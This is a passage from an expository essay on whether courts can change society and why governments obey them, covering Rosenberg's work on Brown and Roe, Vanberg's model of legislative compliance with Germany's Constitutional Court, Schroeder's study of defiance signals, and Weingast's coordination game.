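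In the six border states and the District of Columbia, which had also had legal segregation, the figure was 54.8 per cent. Officials there had mostly come out for integration soon after the ruling. The comparison is among the best evidence Rosenberg has, because the two regions had the same law but different local politics. It also counts against him a little, because about 280,000 Black children in the border region were in mixed schools before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and *Brown* probably had a good deal to do with it. Rosenberg can answer that willing officials are one of his conditions, but the ruling still seems to have mattered where officials were prepared to use it.

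### Soldiers at Little Rock

In September 1957 a federal court order required Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, to admit nine Black students. Governor Orval Faubus openly defied the order by sending the state's National Guard to keep them out. President Eisenhower then sent the 101st Airborne Division to protect the students, and federal troops stayed until the end of the school year. Chief Justice Taney had no such help in 1861, when the army was the one disobeying him.

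The case reached the Supreme Court the next year, and the justices heard it in a special session, only the fifth in 38 years. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) they held that violence and disorder could not justify sacrificing the students' rights. They quoted *Marbury* on the judiciary's duty to say what the law is. All nine justices signed the opinion individually, which had never happened before.

The soldiers got nine students into one school for one year. Faubus then closed the city's high schools for the following year rather than integrate them. By June 1963, only 69 of the 7,700 students at Little Rock's formerly white secondary schools were Black. Faubus had won re-election in a landslide in 1958, and in a Gallup poll that December, Americans named him one of the ten men they most admired. Eisenhower had used force to uphold a particular court order but had not backed the courts with a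 policy of desegregation, and he could hardly have stationed troops in two thousand districts.

Rosenberg uses Little Rock against critics who blame the Court's timidity in *Brown II*. The law professor Charles Ogletree, for example, argued that the ruling's vague standard helped segregationists. Rosenberg replies that if stronger words would have worked, they should have worked in *Cooper*. He adds that the Court had clearly forbidden segregated seating on interstate buses in 1946, yet in 1961 white mobs attacked an integrated group of passengers in Alabama, and someone firebombed one of their buses.

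Voting is a better comparison because there are registration figures. In 100 Southern counties, Black registration rose from about 5 per cent in 1956 to 8.3 per cent in 1963, despite 36 federal lawsuits. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 then let federal officials bypass state officials, and more than 300,000 Black Southerners were on the rolls within a few months. A firm deadline in 1955, before the resistance had organised, might still have helped somewhat. Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?*, cites research from other countries in which concrete deadlines and continued monitoring often made court orders effective. But those remedies probably work better on slow officials than on hostile ones.

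### Federal money, and then the judges again

In 1964, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, and Title VI of the act allowed the federal education department to cut off money to any programme that discriminated. A year later, the Elementary and Secondary Education Act created large new grants for schools with poor children, many of them in the South. Federal money rose from between 4.6 and 11.1 per cent of Southern states' school budgets in 1963–64 to between 12 and 27.8 per cent in 1971–72.

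Cascio and colleagues assembled records from more than nine hundred Southern school districts to find out when each began to desegregate. Their data exclude Mississippi and Texas.

| Year | Districts with any mixed school | Black pupils in all-Black schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | One district | Almost all |
| 1960 | 3.2% | Almost all |
| 1964 | 26% | 99% |
| 1966 | 99% | Not available |
| 1970 | Almost all | 5% |
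| 1976 | All | 3% |

Rosenberg reports that 1.2 per cent of Black pupils in the eleven Southern states attended school with whites in 1963–64, and over 91 per cent did in 1972–73. No state exceeded 5.5 per cent in the earlier year, and none was below 80 per cent in the later one.

The timing fits Rosenberg's theory, but in the same years Black Southerners gained the vote, the Justice Department gained the power to sue school districts, and towns that wanted new factories had reason to avoid a fight over schools. In *Paying for Progress* (2009), Cascio, Gordon and colleagues used a quirk in the grant formula to isolate the effect of the money. Each district's grant depended on its number of poor children multiplied by half of its state's average spending per pupil. Two equally poor districts in different states therefore stood to lose different amounts if they stayed segregated.

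Districts with more money at risk desegregated more. The researchers defined token desegregation as having less than 2 per cent of Black pupils in mixed schools. For each extra $100 per pupil at risk in 1966, in 2007 dollars, a district was about 8 percentage points less likely to remain at that level. They estimated that moving the average district past tokenism would have taken $1,200 per pupil, or 72 per cent of what Southern schools then spent on each pupil. Many white school boards were evidently willing to give up a lot of money to keep their schools segregated.

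In 1966, however, the federal government asked for little. The districts that responded to larger grants moved only slightly, to between 2 and 6 per cent. Many Southern districts adopted "freedom-of-choice" plans, which let families apply to any school. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights observed that white pupils seldom if ever chose a mostly Black one. In 1968, 72 per cent of Black pupils in the average district would still have had to change schools for every school to match the district's racial mix. By 1970, that share had fallen to 25 per cent.

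According to Cascio and colleagues, the share of Black pupils in all-Black schools fell between 1964 and 1970, and about half of that fall came before the Supreme Court toughened its demands in 1968. The courts played a large part in the rest. In *Green v. County School Board* (1968), the Supreme Court demanded plans that would work immediately, and in 1969 it abandoned "all deliberate speed" altogether. Meanwhile, Richard Nixon's administration was retreating from funding cut-offs. *Paying for Progress* found that the grants did less than later court orders to bring Black and white children together, though districts with larger grants at stake were less likely to need a court order by 1970.

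Rosenberg argues that judges succeeded only after Congress had given them tools and made resistance expensive. This seems right and fits his list of conditions. But the district records contradict the simple version of his argument, in which Congress desegregated the schools and the courts played no part. Judges achieved little in the South without political support, and the extra money at stake in 1966 produced mostly small gestures. All-Black schools nearly disappeared only once judicial and financial pressure were both in place.

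### Whether Brown inspired the movement

A ruling that nobody obeys might still change minds or encourage protest. Rosenberg says he planned to write a book making this argument but gave it up when he could not find the evidence.

Rosenberg reasoned that if *Brown* had worked in this indirect way, it should have left traces. Newspapers should have written more about civil rights after 1954, but he found no sustained increase, only an upward drift with peaks at dramatic events such as the boycott of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, which began in December 1955. Members of Congress rarely mentioned *Brown* when they debated the civil rights bills of 1957, 1960 and 1964. White opinion on race was changing slowly and did not speed up after the decision. The number of demonstrations did not rise much immediately afterwards, and the people who later organised them rarely named *Brown* as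 their reason. Rosenberg gave more weight to Black migration to Northern cities, where Black people could vote, and to Cold War rivalry for the friendship of newly independent countries.

Some of Rosenberg's measures are weak. Tushnet points out that the Black press was often conservative on race, so its caution about *Brown* is poor evidence of what its readers thought. He also thinks that Rosenberg asked the wrong question about the movement's leaders. They already knew that segregation was wrong but needed some sign that they could win, and *Brown* was the first from the top of a major national institution. At the first mass meeting of the Montgomery boycott, Martin Luther King told the crowd, "If we are wrong, the Supreme Court of this nation is wrong."

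Rosenberg considers such remarks trivial unless someone can show that the movement would have failed without the ruling. He also objects that his critics call inspiration too subtle to measure and then conclude that it must have been important. He is right that this doesn't follow, but the same difficulty limits his own conclusion, because newspaper counts and opinion polls would probably not show a change in how a few thousand activists rated their chances of success.

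The political scientist Michael McCann treats law as a resource as well as a constraint, and focuses on how ordinary people use it in conflicts. In *Rights at Work* (1994) he studied campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women. Activists used lawsuits to recruit members and put pressure on employers, even after judges had turned against their legal claims, so on his account a movement can gain from a case it loses. Rosenberg praises this work but thinks it too local to support general conclusions. He adds that winning can do harm. After *Roe v. Wade* (1973), in which the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion, many supporters of abortion rights stopped campaigning, while their opponents organised.

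The legal historian Michael Klarman thinks *Brown* mattered, mainly through the anger it caused. As Tushnet summarises Klarman's *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), white Southern politicians had been moving slowly towards a milder form of segregation. *Brown* ended that and helped candidates who promised to fight desegregation. These politicians encouraged or tolerated violence against peaceful demonstrators, and Northern voters who saw it on television turned against the South. Their representatives then passed the civil rights laws.

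Rosenberg accepts that *Brown* caused the fury in the South, but he distinguishes having an impact from advancing a reform. This does not quite answer Klarman's argument that the fury led to the reform. Still, the backlash theory offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to rely on courts. Under that theory, the ruling brought results through disobedience, ten years late and after several deaths, which no lawyer in 1954 could have planned on.

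Tushnet's criticism is different and resembles Dahl's view that enough political leaders agreed with *Brown* to protect the Court. Franklin Roosevelt's Justice Department had attacked the Southern Democrats' whites-only primaries, partly because those Democrats obstructed his economic programme. Roosevelt also appointed justices who were liberal on economics and, as it turned out, usually on race. If the Court was working with a national coalition against a regional one, asking whether it could prevail over the other branches alone overlooks much of what it was doing.

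### Abortion before and after Roe

*Roe* was more effective than *Brown*, as Rosenberg's theory predicts. A desegregation ruling requires a school board to act, but after *Roe* a doctor or private clinic could begin offering abortions where there was demand, whatever local officials thought. Rosenberg calls this implementation by the market. Precedent and much elite opinion also favoured the change, and federal politicians offered little opposition.

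Even here he credits the Court with less than most people do. Doctors performed nearly 600,000 legal abortions in 1972, the year before *Roe*, and eighteen states had already reformed their laws. The number of legal abortions began rising two or three years before the decision and kept rising for about two decades. It stayed much lower in conservative states, where the ruling ought to have made the most difference. In his reply to critics, written while *Roe* still stood, Rosenberg conceded that it had produced significant though limited reform. According to Dixon, he goes further in the third edition of *The Hollow Hope* (2023), arguing that *Roe* did not materially raise the rate of legal abortions.

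He also found no large shift in public support for abortion after *Roe*. Epstein, who otherwise found the book persuasive, thought this analysis too casual. She cited research by Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki that found the decision had polarised the public, which can happen without changing average support.

States found ways around *Roe* while it was in force. In 2021 Texas passed a law that left enforcement to private people, who could sue over an abortion for at least $10,000 without having been injured themselves. This new kind of law let Texas evade *Roe* because judges had no obvious official to restrain.

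In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and let each state decide whether to allow abortion. Rosenberg had already predicted that if *Roe* fell, the worst outcome for supporters of abortion rights would be a modest long-run decline in the number of legal abortions, because demand would remain and many states would protect access. He stands by this in the third edition, pointing to states that have guaranteed or funded access, large companies that pay for employees to travel, clinics that have expanded and providers that supply abortion pills.

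Dixon doubts that the effects are so mild. Within 100 days of *Dobbs*, 66 clinics in fifteen states had stopped providing abortions. Yet the national total rose to more than a million in 2023, about a tenth more than in 2020, according to an estimate by the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. So far, this fits Rosenberg's prediction about the total. But the total doesn't show who has to travel, how far, and who cannot manage it, and Dixon argues that a court ruling is most likely to matter for poor and young women.

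*Dobbs* is also an odd test of what courts can do, because the justices did not order anyone to provide or refuse anything. They stopped protecting clinics from state legislatures, and the clinics closed quickly because the states had police and prosecutors to punish them. This is consistent with Rosenberg's belief that courts achieve little without somebody else's power.

### What would have happened anyway

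If a ruling changed nothing, events would have gone much the same way without it. Rosenberg accepts this and describes what he thinks would have happened if the Court had never decided *Brown*. The civil rights movement would still have arisen, and Congress would have passed the same laws. Eventually a Southern school district, caught between a state law requiring segregation and a federal law threatening its grants, would have sued, and the Court would have struck down the state law in a minor case that few people would remember.

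He calls this story plausible and does not claim to have proved it. One weak point is that cutting off a school's federal money would probably have been harder without *Brown*. Title VI banned discrimination in programmes that received federal money, but before *Brown* the Supreme Court had held that separate facilities were lawful if they were equal. Without *Brown*, officials enforcing the ban would have had to decide for themselves that separate schools were discriminatory, or Congress would have had to say so. Either could have happened, but *Brown* had settled the question ten years before Title VI was passed.

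Rosenberg counted the precedents that made *Brown* possible among its favourable circumstances, and came close to calling the lawyers lucky. Epstein replied that the NAACP's lawyers had brought many of those cases themselves. If litigation can create some of the conditions for its own success, a researcher cannot treat those conditions as an independent explanation of that success.

Rosenberg's argument also risks being circular. When a ruling fails, he can point to a missing condition, and when one succeeds, he can usually find a reward, a cost, a market or a willing official. He treats same-sex marriage this way in the third edition. The Court required every state to allow it in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), and Rosenberg says the justices accelerated a trend that already had strong and growing support, and brought the remaining states into line. He may well be right, but the ruling was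 a large change for couples in those states, and several of his critics think speeding up a reform should count as an achievement.

### Rulings that judges can carry out themselves

Matthew Hall, who co-wrote the study of 260 statutes described earlier, offered a simpler way to sort the successes from the failures. In *The Nature of Supreme Court Power* (2011), he compared people's behaviour before and after major rulings on many subjects. He found that the Court usually succeeded when lower courts could put its ruling into effect directly. When it had to rely on people outside the courts, the result depended on whether the ruling was popular.

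The distinction depends on who has to act. If the Supreme Court forbids a certain kind of criminal conviction, trial judges can comply by refusing to convict, and a prosecutor who disagrees cannot get the conviction any other way. *Brown* required thousands of school boards to redraw their attendance rules, in places where most white voters hated the idea. *Roe* is arguably closer to the rulings on convictions, because a state could punish a doctor for performing an abortion only through a court, and after 1973 judges would not cooperate. This may explain the success of *Roe* better than the market does, since clinics could not have opened freely if their doctors still faced prison.

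Brutus had made much the same point in 1788. Hall's evidence suggests that courts are stronger than Rosenberg claimed. They seem to have real power over policies that pass through a courtroom, but to depend on other people's goodwill for the rest. Rosenberg chose to study nationwide social reform, which mostly happens outside courtrooms, so his cases were likely to make courts look weak.

Dixon's examples from abroad support a moderate position. In 2001 the Supreme Court of India ordered that free school lunches be introduced nationwide, and she and Rishad Chowdhury concluded that the court played a meaningful part in expanding the programme. The court could do this partly because a social movement and many politicians already supported the idea. Dixon describes courts in such circumstances as a source of "qualified hope".

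Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested the question across countries in *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018). Comparing many countries, rather than studying one country's history, lets researchers test whether governments treat people better where the constitution promises a right, and whether strong courts make that promise more effective. Chilton and Versteeg found that courts made little difference. Dixon reports that they also found only a limited effect from writing a right into the constitution.

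Comparisons of this kind are rough because countries differ in too many ways for researchers to hold everything else equal, and a measure of how well a government respects a right may miss the gains of a small group. Dixon thinks the study plays down such gains, for example when a court extends an existing benefit to people whom a law had overlooked. But Chilton and Versteeg did find an exception, which is that constitutional rights had more effect where an organisation had a clear incentive to enforce them. This fits both McCann's campaigns and the history of the NAACP. A union has members, money and an obvious reason to fight for the right to organise, and it can strike as well as sue, while people at risk of torture seldom have anything comparable.

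## Why governments obey: Vanberg's theory of compliance, 2001 to 2005

Many Southern school boards disregarded *Brown* for a decade, but governments in established democracies usually obey constitutional rulings against them. They rewrite tax laws and release prisoners because judges tell them to, and soldiers rarely have to enforce the rulings. This is puzzling if Hamilton was right that courts have neither force nor money, because we would expect officials who have both to obey only when it suits them.

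The political scientist Georg Vanberg proposed in a 2001 article, and developed in a 2005 book, the theory that elected politicians obey courts because voters may punish them if they don't. This works only if voters respect the court and are likely to find out about disobedience. Both conditions vary, so the same court can be strong on one subject and weak on another.

Vanberg tested the theory on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. The founders of West Germany created it after the Nazi dictatorship. Konrad Adenauer, later the first chancellor, told the constitutional convention that a parliamentary majority could also be a dictatorship, and that he wanted a constitutional court to protect against that. Other German courts can refer a federal law to it but cannot strike the law down themselves. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the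 Bundestag, the federal parliament, can ask for a ruling even when there is no lawsuit. According to an American review of Vanberg's book, *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2006), the court has greater powers of review than the US Supreme Court. However, it has no more power than the Supreme Court to enforce its rulings.

### Crosses in Bavarian classrooms

Vanberg begins *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* with a ruling from August 1995. A Bavarian school ordinance required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. Some parents who followed Rudolf Steiner's philosophy objected that their children had to "learn beneath the cross". The court agreed that this violated their religious freedom and struck down that part of the ordinance.

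Church leaders and Christian Democratic politicians attacked the decision within days, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl called it "incomprehensible". The court hastily issued a press release saying it had "misformulated" the first sentence of its ruling. The correction seemed to mean that only the state's order to hang crosses was unlawful, not the crosses themselves, but it calmed hardly anyone. Bavaria's premier, Edmund Stoiber, promised that the crucifixes would stay, and one of the judges in the majority wrote a newspaper article about why court rulings deserve respect. More than 30,000 people demonstrated in Munich, and a campaign against the ruling collected over 700,000 signatures.

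In late December the Bavarian parliament passed a new law to implement the decision. The law begins by stating that, in light of Bavaria's history and culture, "a cross is displayed in every classroom". If parents object for genuine reasons of faith or belief, the head teacher must look for a compromise that takes the majority's wishes into account as far as possible. The law does not require anyone to take a cross down. One of the court's judges later joked in a lecture that more crucifixes were hanging in Bavarian schoolrooms than before the decision.

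The court had rejected a state order to hang crosses. The parliament evaded the ruling by passing another such order with a complaints procedure, although Stoiber's first promises had sounded more like open defiance. Dissenting parents did gain something, because schools now had to hear their complaints.

The Bavarian parliament had this opportunity because when a court strikes down a law, the legislature usually writes the replacement, and it is often the same legislature that passed the original. Vanberg gives another example. In 1992 the German court struck down a fixed subsidy for every party that won at least 2 per cent of the vote in a federal election, because it gave parties money regardless of how many votes, donations and members they could attract. In 1994 the Bundestag replaced it with a payment of one mark per vote, plus an extra 0.30 marks for each of a party's first five million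 votes. Several constitutional lawyers thought the bonus was the old subsidy in a new form. Fifteen Social Democratic members refused to vote for the bill on constitutional grounds, and the federal president delayed signing it, which no president had done before.

His other example is the US Supreme Court's 1983 ban on the legislative veto, a device that let one house of Congress cancel an executive agency's decision without passing a law. Congress removed it from a number of statutes, but by 1992 it had put legislative vetoes into more than 200 new ones.

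Observers disagree about how common such evasion is in Germany. A 1998 article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading newspaper, concluded that majorities routinely get around rulings that cost them money or reduce their political support. The political scientist Philipp Schroeder considers evasion uncommon but frequent enough to worry the judges. Evasion is hard to count because lawyers often disagree about whether a replacement law satisfies the ruling.

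### The game between legislature and court

Vanberg presented his theory as a game, a simplified model in which a legislative majority and a constitutional court each choose their best move given what the other will probably do. The majority first decides whether to pass a law that may be unconstitutional. If it does, the court upholds the law or strikes it down. If the court strikes it down, the majority chooses whether to comply or evade. Voters make no move, but the majority has to consider how they would react to evasion.

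The players also lack some information. Legislators cannot be sure how the judges will rule, and neither legislators nor judges can be sure that the public will notice an evasion, though both can estimate the chance.

In *Transparency and Judicial Deference* (2004), a chapter of the book, Vanberg names the two conditions that pressure legislators to comply. One is public support for the court. Political scientists call the relevant kind diffuse support, an attachment to a court as an institution that outlasts dislike of particular rulings. People with this attitude may think the judges got a case wrong and still expect the government to obey them.

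The other condition in Vanberg's theory is transparency, which is how likely the public is to notice that a government has evaded a ruling. Enough citizens must hear about the government's response and be convinced that it fails to comply. A government that keeps collecting a forbidden tax is easy to catch, but one that replaces the tax with a complicated levy raising the same money from the same people can plausibly claim to have obeyed. Transparency is generally higher when the subject attracts a lot of public attention.

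Such a game is easiest to solve from the end. At the last move, the majority evades a ruling if it values the policy more than the votes it expects to lose. The judges can foresee this. If they strike down a law and the majority evades the ruling, the policy survives and everyone has seen that the government can ignore the court. Judges who expect evasion may therefore prefer to uphold a law they consider unconstitutional. Legislators, who move first, anticipate this when they decide what to pass.

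When support and transparency are both high, judges strike down laws they consider unconstitutional and the majority complies. Legislators who can predict such rulings will often drop or soften a bill in advance, which political scientists call autolimitation. When either support or transparency is low, judges defer and legislators can largely ignore them. At intermediate levels, judges sometimes risk a ruling and the majority does not comply.

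Judges who always predicted correctly whether a government would comply, and who cared only about avoiding defeat, would never have a ruling evaded. Marshall avoided defiance in *Marbury* in much the same way. When a government does evade a ruling, as in the Bavarian case, the judges must either have misjudged its response or have decided to rule as they thought right and accept the consequences.

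### A simplified example with numbers

This example leaves out most of Vanberg's model, and its numbers are invented. A court has struck down a law. The legislature gains 3 if it evades the ruling and keeps its policy, but if the public notices, it also loses 10 in votes and reputation. Complying brings it 0. If *t* is the chance that the public notices, evading is worth 3 − 10*t* on average, so the legislature evades when *t* is below 0.3.

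If support for the court weakens and the loss falls to 5, evading is worth 3 − 5*t* and the threshold rises to 0.6. The table shows the legislature's expected payoff from evading at different levels of support.

| Loss if the public notices | Chance of notice 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |

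The expected punishment is the loss multiplied by the chance that people notice. If either number is close to zero, the other hardly matters, which is why the theory needs both support and transparency. In the bottom row, the legislature evades even when everyone is certain to notice.

The value of the policy matters too. If evasion were worth 6 instead of 3, the threshold in the top row would double to 0.6. In *Pushing the Limits* (2004), his chapter on party finance, Vanberg argues that legislators are most tempted to evade rulings that affect their parties' basic interests. Subsidies are a good example. Because government and opposition both receive them, the opposition has less reason than usual to expose the government's evasion.

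Now suppose that the judges value a ruling that the legislature obeys at 2, one that it evades at −4, and upholding the law at 0. Evasion has a 0.5 chance of being noticed. The judges strike the law down if they have strong support, because the legislature would obey, but uphold the same law if they have half that support, because it would evade. If they are unsure how much the legislature wants the policy, they should strike the law down only when they are more than two-thirds confident that the legislature will obey.

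### What the German judges did

Nobody can directly measure the chance that voters would have noticed an evasion that never took place, so Vanberg used indirect measures. He collected the published decisions in which either of the court's two senates, its main panels of judges, had ruled directly on a statute between 1983 and 1995. He examined which features of a case made the judges more likely to strike the law down.

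One stand-in for how easily voters could notice noncompliance was whether the court had held an oral hearing, because a public hearing draws attention to a case and makes it harder for a government to ignore the ruling unnoticed. The court was more likely to strike down a law after a hearing, especially if a speaker had argued that the law was unconstitutional. Another stand-in was the complexity of the subject. Few voters can tell whether a revised social insurance formula satisfies a judgment, and the court was less likely to strike down laws on complex subjects such as social insurance and economic regulation.

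The court was also more likely to strike down a law when the current government considered it unconstitutional, as can happen after an election brings new parties to power. Such a government has no reason to evade the ruling. This pattern fits the theory and resembles Dahl's finding that courts are most successful against majorities that have already lost power.

All three results are in the direction Vanberg predicted, but each has another possible explanation. Judges may hold hearings in cases where they already have serious doubts about the law. They may feel unqualified to second-guess parliament on pension formulas. When a government refuses to defend its predecessor's law, the law may simply be bad.

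The oral hearings raise a further problem because the court decides when to hold them. Krehbiel (2016) based a theory of the German court's hearings on this choice in a doctoral dissertation, and the article *The Politics of Judicial Procedures* treats hearings as a tool courts can use to help the public observe a breach. If judges hold a hearing because they intend to strike down a law and want the public watching, they are thinking about evasion much as Vanberg supposed. But then the hearing can't serve as an independent measure of how transparent the case was to begin with.

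Later researchers have tried to measure transparency more concretely. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) describe how this abstract idea in Vanberg's work has become linked to media coverage. Newspaper articles can be counted, but coverage depends partly on what the judges do, since unanimous decisions and separate opinions both seem to encourage it. It also measures attention to the ruling, whereas the theory concerns attention to how the government responds, which might be two years later in an annex to a budget bill.

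Vanberg also interviewed judges and legislators. The legislators told him that their response to a ruling depends partly on how burdensome it is for them. The judges described ways they make rulings less burdensome for politicians. According to Vanberg, judges who expect evasion use these strategies, and they also try to make a case more visible when they do strike down a law. The interviews show that judges and legislators think about compliance, which voting records alone cannot establish, but they don't show how often this changes a ruling.

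Not every judge would accept this description. Verfassungsblog (2011), a German site on constitutional law, reported a talk in which a judge of the court said that the American idea of "judicial restraint" does not apply in Germany. She saw restraint as mostly a personal matter and said each judge had to find the limits of the role. A judge might sincerely hold that view and still be cautious about rulings that parliament would ignore, because finding those limits can include considering what will work. But her account also fits judges who hardly think about evasion at all.

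### Laws passed against legal advice

In December 2008 the Bundestag let federal police secretly monitor suspects' online activities. Constitutional lawyers had warned that the court had struck down nearly the same provisions in a state law a few months earlier. Autolimitation should have led the majority to drop or change the bill, but the majority passed it anyway.

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Schroeder (2022) asked what judges should conclude from such behaviour. He added to Vanberg's theory the assumption that some lawmakers want a policy enough to defy the court, others don't, and judges cannot tell which kind they are facing. Lawmakers give the judges a clue when they pass a law that everyone expects the court to reject.

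To illustrate Vanberg's model, suppose a policy is worth 2 to a compliant lawmaker if it survives, but she loses 3 in wasted time and embarrassment if the court strikes it down. If *q* is the chance that the policy is unconstitutional and the judges strike down every unconstitutional law, the expected value of passing it is 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*. She should pass it only if *q* is below 0.4. A defiant lawmaker will always pass it, because he intends to keep it whatever the court decides.

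Judges lose 1 if they leave an unconstitutional law in force. If they strike it down and the lawmaker defies them, the law stays in force and they lose another 3 in authority, for a total of 4. Striking it down is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of defiance is below one in four. Suppose that only one lawmaker in ten is defiant. As long as a bill is probably constitutional, every lawmaker passes it, so the judges learn nothing about its author and strike down whatever they find unconstitutional.

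Above 0.4, some compliant lawmakers drop their bills. Not all of them do, because if only defiant lawmakers were left, the judges would always back down, and compliant lawmakers could safely pass their bills. Of 30 lawmakers with a doubtful bill, all 3 defiant ones and 9 of the 27 compliant ones pass theirs. A quarter of the resulting laws then have a defiant author. At that level the judges are undecided, so they strike down some of the laws they consider unconstitutional and let others stand.

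If more than a quarter of lawmakers are defiant from the start, the judges uphold everything. The court then avoids further humiliation but no longer checks anyone, which Schroeder calls a "non-compliance trap".

To test the model, Schroeder took 417 provisions from 275 federal laws that the Bundestag had adopted between 1977 and 2015 and that were later challenged before the Federal Constitutional Court. The court struck down 213 of them, or 51 per cent, so it was generally willing to overrule the legislature. He then searched the transcripts of the final debates for lawmakers who had called a provision unconstitutional. Opposition members had objected to 102 provisions and members of the governing parties to only 34. Schroeder gave more weight to the governing parties' objections because raising them embarrassed the members' own side.

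The court was about 10 percentage points more likely to strike down a provision when only the opposition had objected than when nobody had. It was about 21 points less likely to do so when members of the governing parties had also objected than when only the opposition had. On a simple view of judging, the second result should be the opposite, because an objection from the governing parties is better evidence that a law is unconstitutional and should lead the court to strike down more of these laws.

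Schroeder concludes that the judges recognised that the government would not give way. This is plausible, and his interviews from 2017 to 2019 support parts of it. Former judges and law clerks told him that the court reads the parliamentary record carefully. A senior politician said that if the judges want to go into politics, they "will have to get themselves elected to parliament".

Still, the evidence is thin. It rests mainly on 34 provisions, and the government that had ignored its own members' warnings was still in office when the court ruled in only 18 cases. In one of the two main statistical models, the range of uncertainty for the effect of governing members' objections includes zero. The theoretical model also doesn't really predict a fall. With the numbers above, the court strikes down 40 per cent of laws both when *q* is 0.4, because it strikes down all the unconstitutional ones,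 and when *q* is 0.8, because it strikes down half of them. The model explains why the rate might stop rising as the warnings get stronger, but it doesn't fully explain a drop of 21 points.

The objectors may also have been wrong about the law. In the early 1990s, more than 100 members of the governing parties protested against limits on compensation for property expropriated in eastern Germany. The court later upheld the limits, perhaps because it feared the government or perhaps because it found the objections unconvincing. Other disputed laws dealt with asylum, terrorism and aid to eurozone countries in financial trouble, and many judges think governments deserve more latitude in an emergency. Schroeder controlled for the policy area and for whether the main parties of left and right had proposed the law together, but he acknowledges that strategic restraint is difficult to separate from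 honest agreement.

The 2008 surveillance law also shows that warnings of defiance do not always work. According to *Signalling non-compliance threats*, an earlier draft of Schroeder's study, the court found the provisions it reviewed unconstitutional and told parliament to legislate again. The judgment came in April 2016, more than seven years after the law passed. Constitutional scholars soon complained that the new version complied with the judgment in name only.

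### When voters prefer the policy

The Bavarian case is an odd example for a theory based on public scrutiny, because many of the people watching wanted the government to win. Transparency was about as high as it can get, since few rulings have attracted more attention and everyone could see that the crosses were still on the walls.

This is the bottom row of the table in the example above. If the public notices an evasion but hardly minds it, more publicity won't help, and a popular evasion may even win votes. Vanberg's theory allows for this because it requires public support as well as transparency. But diffuse support for a court differs from support for a ruling, and a government cares about the combination of the two. Germans could think highly of their constitutional court and still want this ruling to fail. The theory works best when voters don't care much about the policy but do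 care that politicians "play by the rules", a phrase Schroeder quotes from an earlier article by Vanberg.

Bavaria's politicians made some effort to look obedient. They passed a new law with a procedure for objectors when they could have left the old ordinance in place. Even some critics of the ruling had argued against open defiance. Respect for the court may have affected the form of the response more than its substance. That effect was modest, but it gave the parents a legal procedure they could use.

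Vanberg (2004) also used his findings to answer critics who call constitutional courts undemocratic. If judges need public support to be effective, they are less free to impose their own views than those critics fear. The same argument should worry people who want courts to protect unpopular minorities, because judges will be weakest when most voters dislike those minorities. For example, the Steiner parents, a small group with few allies, got only a conversation with the head teacher.

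### A court that Germans trust

The German court is unusually popular. Kranenpohl reports in *Die gesellschaftlichen Legitimationsgrundlagen der Verfassungsrechtsprechung*, an article on why Germans accept the court's authority, that it always comes first in surveys of trust in state institutions. Politicians elsewhere may have much less to fear from ignoring their judges. In a dissertation, Sternberg (2019) compares Germany with France, where the constitutional court has weaker support, and also concludes that compliance depends on public support and on people's ability to monitor legislators.

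If legislators evade even Germany's most trusted court, evasion is probably at least as tempting in countries where the court has less public support. But the German evidence cannot establish how much support a court needs to secure compliance, because it all comes from a popular court.

Other countries have not always obeyed their constitutional courts. The first president of Italy's constitutional court resigned in protest after the government repeatedly failed to enforce the court's decisions. Vanberg, drawing on the work of the political scientist Mary Volcansek, recounts that in the 1980s and 1990s the same court twice set out what a lawful statute on media pluralism had to contain, and both times parliament passed one that did not conform.

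Governments may also obey for reasons that have little to do with angry voters. In *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency* (2004), the chapter that sets out his theory, Vanberg lists several rival explanations. Parties that expect to lose power eventually may want independent judges to protect them in opposition. Parties or governments that would all gain from keeping a bargain, but are each tempted to cheat, may value a court that holds them to it. Legislators may learn something useful when judges review their laws.

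These explanations can all be partly true, and they are hard to separate in Germany, where governing parties faced both a popular court and elections they might lose. A government that obeyed in 1990 may have feared that voters would punish defiance at the next election, or it may have wanted the court's protection after the following one, which it expected to lose. The distinction matters in a country where one party expects to rule indefinitely. Such a party has no use for judges as insurance, so its compliance would depend almost entirely on public support for the court.

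A court can also obtain obedience through a law that punishes defiance, as in Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's constitutional court often sided with Moscow against regional governments that claimed sovereignty. The regions routinely ignored the rulings, and one refused even to publish them. In late 2001 President Vladimir Putin pushed through a law that set strict deadlines for complying with the court's decisions. The law punished regional governments that missed the deadlines, but not federal institutions.

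## How courts have raised the cost of defiance

Few courts can rely on a president to pass a law punishing those who ignore them, as Putin did for Russia's courts. Most rely on other people to punish defiance, such as the voters in Vanberg's theory. But one angry voter cannot punish a government, and a voter with no stake in the case has little reason to be angry. Several political scientists have therefore studied how people come to resist a government together and how judges can help them.

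### Two groups and a ruler

Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats respect for rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. In its model, a ruler faces two groups and fails if both resist. He can defeat either group if it resists alone, so he exploits one and hopes the other will not help it resist.

The numbers are invented. Each group starts with 8, and the ruler tries to take 3 from A. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance works. Each cell shows A's payoff, then B's.

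| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| A gives in | 5, 7 | 5, 8 |

A should resist if B will join, since 7 is better than 5, and give in if B will stay out, since 5 is better than 4. If A is unsure and *p* is the chance that B will join, resisting is worth 4 + 3*p* on average, compared with 5 for giving in, so A should resist if *p* is more than one-third.

B has less reason to act because the ruler is taking nothing from B. In a single encounter, B therefore does best by staying out, whatever A does. If A realises this, A gives in and the ruler gets his 3.

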